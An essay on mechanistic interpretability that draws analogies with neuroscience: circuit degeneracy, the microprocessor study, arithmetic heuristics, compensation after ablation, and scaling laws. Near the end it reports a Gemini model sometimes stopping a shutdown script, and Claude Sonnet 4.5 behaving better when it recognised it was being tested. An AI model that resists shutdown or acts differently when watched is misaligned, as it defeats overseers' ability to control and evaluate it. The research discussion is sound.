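Neuroscientists call a related problem *degeneracy*. In crabs and lobsters, a few neurons produce the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three types of cell fire bursts in a fixed order to move part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different conductances and connection strengths, and found that very different combinations could produce almost the same rhythm.

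Neural circuit models can have many parameters, and different combinations of values can produce similar behavior. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* has only three cells, but each cell has nine kinds of membrane current, and seven synapses connect the cells. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simpler model circuits selected for closely matched timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values.

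The rhythm therefore cannot reveal the conductances, but other experiments can, since circuits that look identical when undisturbed can respond differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating cells. This shifts the cells' timing, and the size of the shifts shows how strongly the cells are connected.

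This is a milder problem than the one Méloux and colleagues describe. Each animal has one set of conductances, which physiologists could in principle measure. The model circuits also have the same parts and differ only in their parameter values, much as networks trained on modular addition learn different frequencies. With an artificial network, researchers already have all the parameter values but must decide which combinations to treat as parts, and more measurements may not help them decide.

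### Ways to choose

The simplicity of the algorithm alone is a poor guide to which explanation is right. Written with "and", "or" and "not", (a or b) and not (a and b) takes four operations, whereas the equivalent (a and not b) or (b and not a) takes five. Preferring the simpler one would mean choosing the first even for a network whose neurons plainly compute the second. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

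Simplicity is more useful if it also covers the mapping. The principle of *minimum description length* favours the explanation with the smallest total

$$L(\text{algorithm}) + L(\text{mapping}) + L(\text{errors})$$

where L is the length of a complete description in some fixed code. A mapping that does all of the algorithm's work will be long, so the total penalises the constructions in the theorem. Researchers have used a similar principle for linear probes, which raised the same worry that a complex probe might learn the answer for itself. But the lengths depend on the choice of code, and that choice can decide a close contest. If "x and not y" counts as a single operation, both versions of XOR take three.

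Held-out tests don't depend on a choice of code. Researchers can fit a mapping on some inputs and interventions and test it on others, preferably of a different kind, such as unfamiliar names or tokens of a different frequency. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and stating its uncertainty. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, probes, causal analyses and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Held-out tests can eliminate many bad explanations, but several good ones may pass.

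In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a broader set of criteria, called *explanatory virtues*, drawn from several philosophical accounts of what makes one theory better than another. They apply these criteria to four methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, and find that the methods often neglect simplicity, unification, general laws and "co-explanation" (roughly, accounting for several facts together). The virtues are sensible, but they can conflict, and the XOR example shows that the more virtuous explanation can be false of a particular network. They are most useful for deciding which explanation to test next, or for choosing between explanations that no available test can separate.

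### Would several true explanations be a defect?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether uniqueness matters. For predicting or controlling a network, any explanation that works reliably may be good enough. Classical mechanics also has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and few people see this as a failure of physics.

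Having several true explanations is not a problem if they are compatible. Two explanations may differ only in notation, as when one uses an intermediate value and the other uses its negation. A coarse description and a detailed one can both be correct. If two neurons each carry "a or b", an explanation that mentions only one of them is true but incomplete, and a researcher who wants to disable that step needs to know about both.

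Other explanations contradict each other, so at most one can be true. Llama either uses the two directions found with the map to carry the one, or it does not. Both views imply the same result when someone swaps the values along those directions, but different results when someone removes them. For anyone who wants to correct the model's arithmetic, that difference matters much more than how many explanations passed the swapping test.

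## Where the generality criterion fails for networks

Deng's generality criterion asks for a few hypotheses that hold for a whole type. It makes sense for a nerve membrane, even though his own law for ion channels failed. Nobody knew in advance what law the channels follow. They come in kinds that existed before anyone studied them, and a handful of kinds is enough to produce an impulse. A poison that blocks one kind leaves the others working as before. Researchers can't assume that any of these conditions holds in a trained network.

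### A law that every unit already obeys

A law relating voltage to conductance would have been a discovery in 1952, but the corresponding law for an artificial neuron is already written in the program that runs the network, so nobody has to discover it. That law is a single hypothesis with no exceptions, so it meets Deng's standard better than anything physiologists have found.

But the law also holds for a network with random weights, so it can't explain why a trained model answers "Paris" and an untrained one produces gibberish. Newton's law needs additional facts too, but predicting a planet's orbit takes only a few masses, positions and velocities, whereas predicting a language model's output takes all of its weights. The formula fits on one line, while the weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes, as Hendrycks and Hiscott point out in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for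 Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

Computer chips are similar. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Its 3,510 transistors are all of one physical type, and each follows the same simple, known rule. Someone who knew only that rule could not tell that the chip contains adders and registers, let alone how it runs *Donkey Kong*.

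A good reply is that the laws worth finding are about groups of units. The wave hypothesis for modular addition and the match-and-copy rule for induction heads are not written in the program, and they hold across many networks. But this reply changes what counts as a type, because engineers defined "attention head" before training began, while "induction head" is a name for something that some attention heads turn out to do.

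### Types made by genes and types made by training

A cell makes its channels of a given kind from the same genes, so a physiologist who has studied a few of them can expect the others to behave the same way. Neurons in a trained network have no comparable shared specification, and gradient descent generally gives two neurons in the same layer different weights and different roles.

Researchers can still sort units by what they do, but a sorting algorithm may find several types where there is only one. Other researchers had used such an algorithm on the 6502's wiring diagram, and it picked out transistors that hold a value between ticks of the clock, transistors that mostly act as inverters, and transistors that control particular registers. Jonas and Kording object that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and that the groups reflect where each transistor sits in the circuit.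 The groups have some meaning, since holding a value is a real function, but they don't show how the same transistor would behave if someone wired it differently.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, list the universality of features and circuits among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability. The best argument for it is that networks trained on similar text face similar problems and may arrive at similar solutions. Numbers are a promising case. According to *Close enough?* (2026), language models represent numbers with periodic waves, much as the small networks for modular addition do.

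Evolution also produces convergence. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately, and knowing how one works helps a great deal in understanding the other. But the octopus eye lacks the human eye's blind spot, because its nerve fibres leave from behind the retina. Types that arise by convergence can be real, but researchers have to check whether each new network has them and how far the resemblance goes.

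### How short can the description be?

A network that adds modulo 113 has to give 12,769 answers. Writing them all in a table would take about 87,000 bits, and the trigonometric rule replaces that table with a few lines.

Facts are harder to compress. Suppose a model has learned the capitals of 200 countries. Even someone who already had both lists of names would need

$$\log_2(200!) \approx 1{,}245 \text{ bits}$$

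to record which capital goes with which country, if the pairing follows no rule. Knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru is no help with Mongolia. A general hypothesis might explain how a model looks up a capital, but it can't replace the table.

Arithmetic is a better test of whether a few hypotheses suffice, because short rules for it exist and a network could have learned them. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such a rule in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024).

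They gave the model problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced activations with those from a different problem to find which components mattered. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough for most of the model's performance on a given operation. Many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range.

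Rules like this can combine to give an exact answer. Suppose a second neuron favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 satisfies all three.

Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules by hand, and a program matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. They then removed all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several relevant rules lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number for irrelevant rules.

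They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. The problems Llama got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

There may be only a few kinds of rule, but each neuron has its own range or remainder, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only to that operation. As with Deng's law, only the form of the rules is general, and here there are thousands of constants to fill in.

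Other researchers have found evidence of more general methods. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out both sides. Some researchers have proposed that certain mid-sized models use a version of the Clock algorithm in which numbers lie along a helix, and others have found attention heads in such models that pass on carries. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Tanja Baeumel and colleagues argue that models work digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number is a single token.

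The two sides may partly be describing the same thing. If a neuron favours answers ending in 8, its activation repeats every ten numbers, so it follows a wave with a period of ten. A neuron that favours a range of answers resembles one crest of a much slower wave. *Close enough?* cites a 2024 study in which MLP layers used slow waves to estimate the size of an answer and attention layers used fast ones for remainders. The apparent bag of heuristics could be a single algorithm seen one neuron at a time. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves exist but regard them as only part of the mechanism. They also note that the 2024 study used models with extra training on arithmetic.

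Errors could help to decide between these explanations. If the network adds using narrow rules with gaps, its mistakes should occur in the gaps, whereas if it uses waves, they should follow from distortions in the waves. *Close enough?* reports some support for the second prediction, since accuracy depends on how closely the network's representation of the answer follows a sine wave. It also describes a model of errors in long additions, where answers are often off by one, apparently because noise pushes a carry across a digit boundary.

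The evidence so far suggests that explaining arithmetic in these models takes many more hypotheses than explaining modular addition in a small network, but perhaps fewer than the neuron-by-neuron description implies. This evidence comes from fairly small models that put several digits in one token. A model that reads digits separately might have learned something closer to the method taught in school.

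### When a removed part seems to be replaced

Because tetrodotoxin blocks only the sodium current in a clamped axon, physiologists could isolate that current by subtracting a record made with the toxin from one made without it. Subtraction works less well in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments in which removing one attention layer caused a later one to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

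Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 if the earlier one is missing. Removing the earlier head lowers the score by only 1, so the experiment understates its contribution by two-thirds. If components really changed function whenever researchers disturbed their neighbours, it would be hard to state a general hypothesis about what a component does, and even harder to test it.

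But weights don't change during such an experiment. A later neuron computes the same function as before, on a different input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the function is often very simple. They write a later component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

where λ is the strength of the signal from the earlier component. It is 1 in normal operation, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the experimenter substitutes the signal for the opposite answer. The constants b and γ belong to the later component. If b is 1 and γ is −3, the component normally contributes −2, which works against the answer. When the signal disappears it contributes +1. It seems to have come to the rescue, although it followed the same line throughout.

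Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models from different developers, using a task in which the models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons and measured 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Lines fitted to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of about 9% of each component's range.

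But this is interpolation, and many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range. The responses level off beyond λ = −1. The weights provide better evidence. γ tended to be larger in magnitude where the earlier neuron's output weights lined up with the later component's input weights (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82), and one can calculate this alignment without running the model. The alignment doesn't predict the sign of γ, so one can't use it to identify which components will compensate.

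Compensation also occurs in axons. Without a voltage clamp, blocking the sodium current with a poison changes the voltage, which changes the potassium conductance even though the poison doesn't act on potassium channels. A clamp prevents this. Interpretability researchers can similarly isolate the direct effect of removing a component by holding later components at their original activations. A general hypothesis can therefore hold despite compensation if it describes how a component responds to its inputs, but not if it assigns the component a fixed contribution to the answer.

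### A microprocessor as a test case

The chip study is mainly a warning about methods. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience analyses to the 6502 to see whether these would recover what engineers already know about it. They had its complete wiring diagram and a simulation that gave the state of every transistor while the chip started up three games.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games. Each of these transistors only helps with some simple function, such as adding two bits, that the games use in different ways, so it would be misleading to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

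Other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for inferring causes from timing correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that compresses all the activity into a few signals found the chip's clock but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

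*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), an earlier parable, makes the same criticism. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that the ones with faulty displays have damaged video cards, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

Interpretability researchers also remove components and look for activations that track some property of the input, so the warning applies to them. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts of the chip would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation, because starting a game uses many of its functions at once. But researchers studying a language model have an advantage over Jonas and Kording, because they can come close to isolating a single operation by choosing prompts that differ in one number or one word. They can also test a hypothesis on as many new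 inputs as they like.

Full access doesn't supply the hypothesis, though. Engineers had the ideas of a register and an adder before they built the chip, and nobody has a comparable set of plans for a language model. Similarly, as He, Achterberg and colleagues mention, a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain the worm's behavior.

### Looking for general laws in training

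Deng's criterion may be better suited to how networks learn than to what any one network has learned. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "learning mechanics" is emerging that would describe training with a few mathematical laws. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

The update rule for gradient descent is already a general law, and on its own it explains as little as the formula for a neuron. Simon and colleagues say that the difficulty is complexity, not hidden equations, and they look for laws about overall quantities. One such quantity is *sharpness*, the steepest curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight, as L = ½sw², where s is the sharpness. A step of gradient descent then gives

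$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta s)\,w$$

If ηs is 1.9, each step multiplies w by −0.9 and the weight shrinks towards zero. If ηs is 2.1, each step multiplies it by −1.1 and the weight swings more and more widely. The boundary is s = 2/η. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically climbs and then levels off close to 2/η. The calculation explains why 2/η is the boundary, but not why the sharpness climbs towards it.

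*Scaling laws* are the best-known regularities in training. They relate a model's loss to the amount of computing power, data or parameters, C:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches. Laboratories use such curves to plan large training runs, but the curves are fitted descriptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the law a "local empirical model", because the slope can differ from one range to another. The fit is also easy to get wrong. If the floor is 1 and α is 0.5, the loss might fall from 2 to 1.1 as the data grows a hundredfold. Someone who ignored the floor would estimate α at 0.13. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that this mistake can easily make the estimate less than half the real value of α.

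The same study trained models to predict random walks on graphs and found power laws that fitted nearly as well as those for natural language. We can therefore infer little from a good fit about which features of language produce the curve.

There are at least two candidate mechanisms. On the more common view, some things appear in the data much more often than others, models learn the frequent ones first, and the exponent α depends on how quickly the frequencies fall off. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that generic features of the models and the task fix the exponents, and that changing the details of the data affects only the coefficients, such as A.

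Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent for data from two properties of the text. The first is how the correlation between tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance n* at which the two are equal:

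$$(n^*)^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The second property is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when one knows more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its loss above the floor falls as

$$(n^*)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so α should be about 0.185. Ten times as much text would then reduce the excess loss by about 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141. Both values agreed reasonably well with the loss curves of the models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained. The theory also implies that the curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling, and they nearly did.

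This result is impressive by the generality criterion, because a few hypotheses cover several network designs and nobody adjusted α to match the curves. One step, the growth of n*, can also be tested separately. But the result depends partly on trained networks, since Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from their models' losses. The models were small, and n* reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models read hundreds of thousands. The margins of error on the two predicted exponents are also wide enough that the exponents might not differ, so they are weak evidence against the view that exponents are the same for all text.

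Even a complete theory of this kind would describe the loss, which is an average over all the text. It would predict how much a model improves with more data, but it would not explain why the model disables a shutdown script.

### Does anyone need the mechanism?

That last example comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay in which Google DeepMind's team explained why it turned away from complete reverse-engineering. In one test, a Gemini model working through maths problems sometimes stopped a script from shutting it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

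In another example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of its alignment tests, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites this as a case where a simple method did better than more complex ones.

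The DeepMind team recommends judging research by *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a real goal. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, and now thinks it learned little from those scores. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team does not claim that more ambitious work is useless.

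Hendrycks and Hiscott are more dismissive. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule, and doubt that anyone could condense terabytes of weights into a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. They also think a summary would leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are. They prefer to study patterns across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly.

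The point about size is correct for some tasks. In modular addition, researchers found a short description that could replace much of the network. But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to cover the whole model. The point about rare cases is stronger. "Active for results between 150 and 180" is a fair summary of a neuron, but such neurons sometimes fail to respond when they should, and the summary doesn't show when this happens.

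A neuroscientist has made the more constructive proposal of finding reduced models of AI systems, that use only a few features, for the conditions that matter most to safety. The proposal is based on work with a detailed simulation of neurons in the rat's brain. The simulated neurons had thousands of parameters, but three features predicted their firing with 97% accuracy for one condition, a passive touch to a whisker under anaesthesia. These features were where on the neuron the inputs arrived, when they arrived, and how recently the neuron had fired. The same features worked for seven neurons with different shapes and ion channels. Active whisking needed further features, so a reduced model may fail once the conditions change.

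In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI makes the main argument for looking for mechanisms, which is that the better people understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working on future models, or at least to give some warning before it fails. Kästner and Crook similarly think that safety requires knowing how a system works as a whole. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures of understanding. A commenter on the essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind, and that even approximate answers are hard to trust because components compensate for one another.

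The history of the nerve impulse partly supports both sides. Hodgkin and Huxley predicted the impulse's speed without knowing about ion channels, but physiologists had to study the inactivation gate to find out where the equations went wrong. Similarly, in the Claude result, subtracting a direction might have revealed how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, or might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Knowing what later layers do with that direction would help to distinguish these explanations.

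*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh's later reply to the DeepMind team, complains that proxy tasks let researchers improve a number without understanding anything. It argues that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". This choice seems too stark, because predicting what a model will do in a new situation can itself be a proxy task, and the DeepMind team explicitly allows such tasks.

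*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI* takes the opposite side and proposes a contest in which any method can be used to predict a model's behaviour under increasingly unfamiliar conditions. In a small pilot, a linear probe on a model's activations did no better than chance outside the conditions used to fit it, while predictions from the model's outward behaviour remained fairly accurate. This is evidence against the probe, but not against mechanistic descriptions, because a probe doesn't describe a mechanism. A circuit that researchers had already checked by intervention would be a more relevant test. If Gao is right, the circuit's predictions should lose less accuracy than a probe's as the conditions become less familiar.
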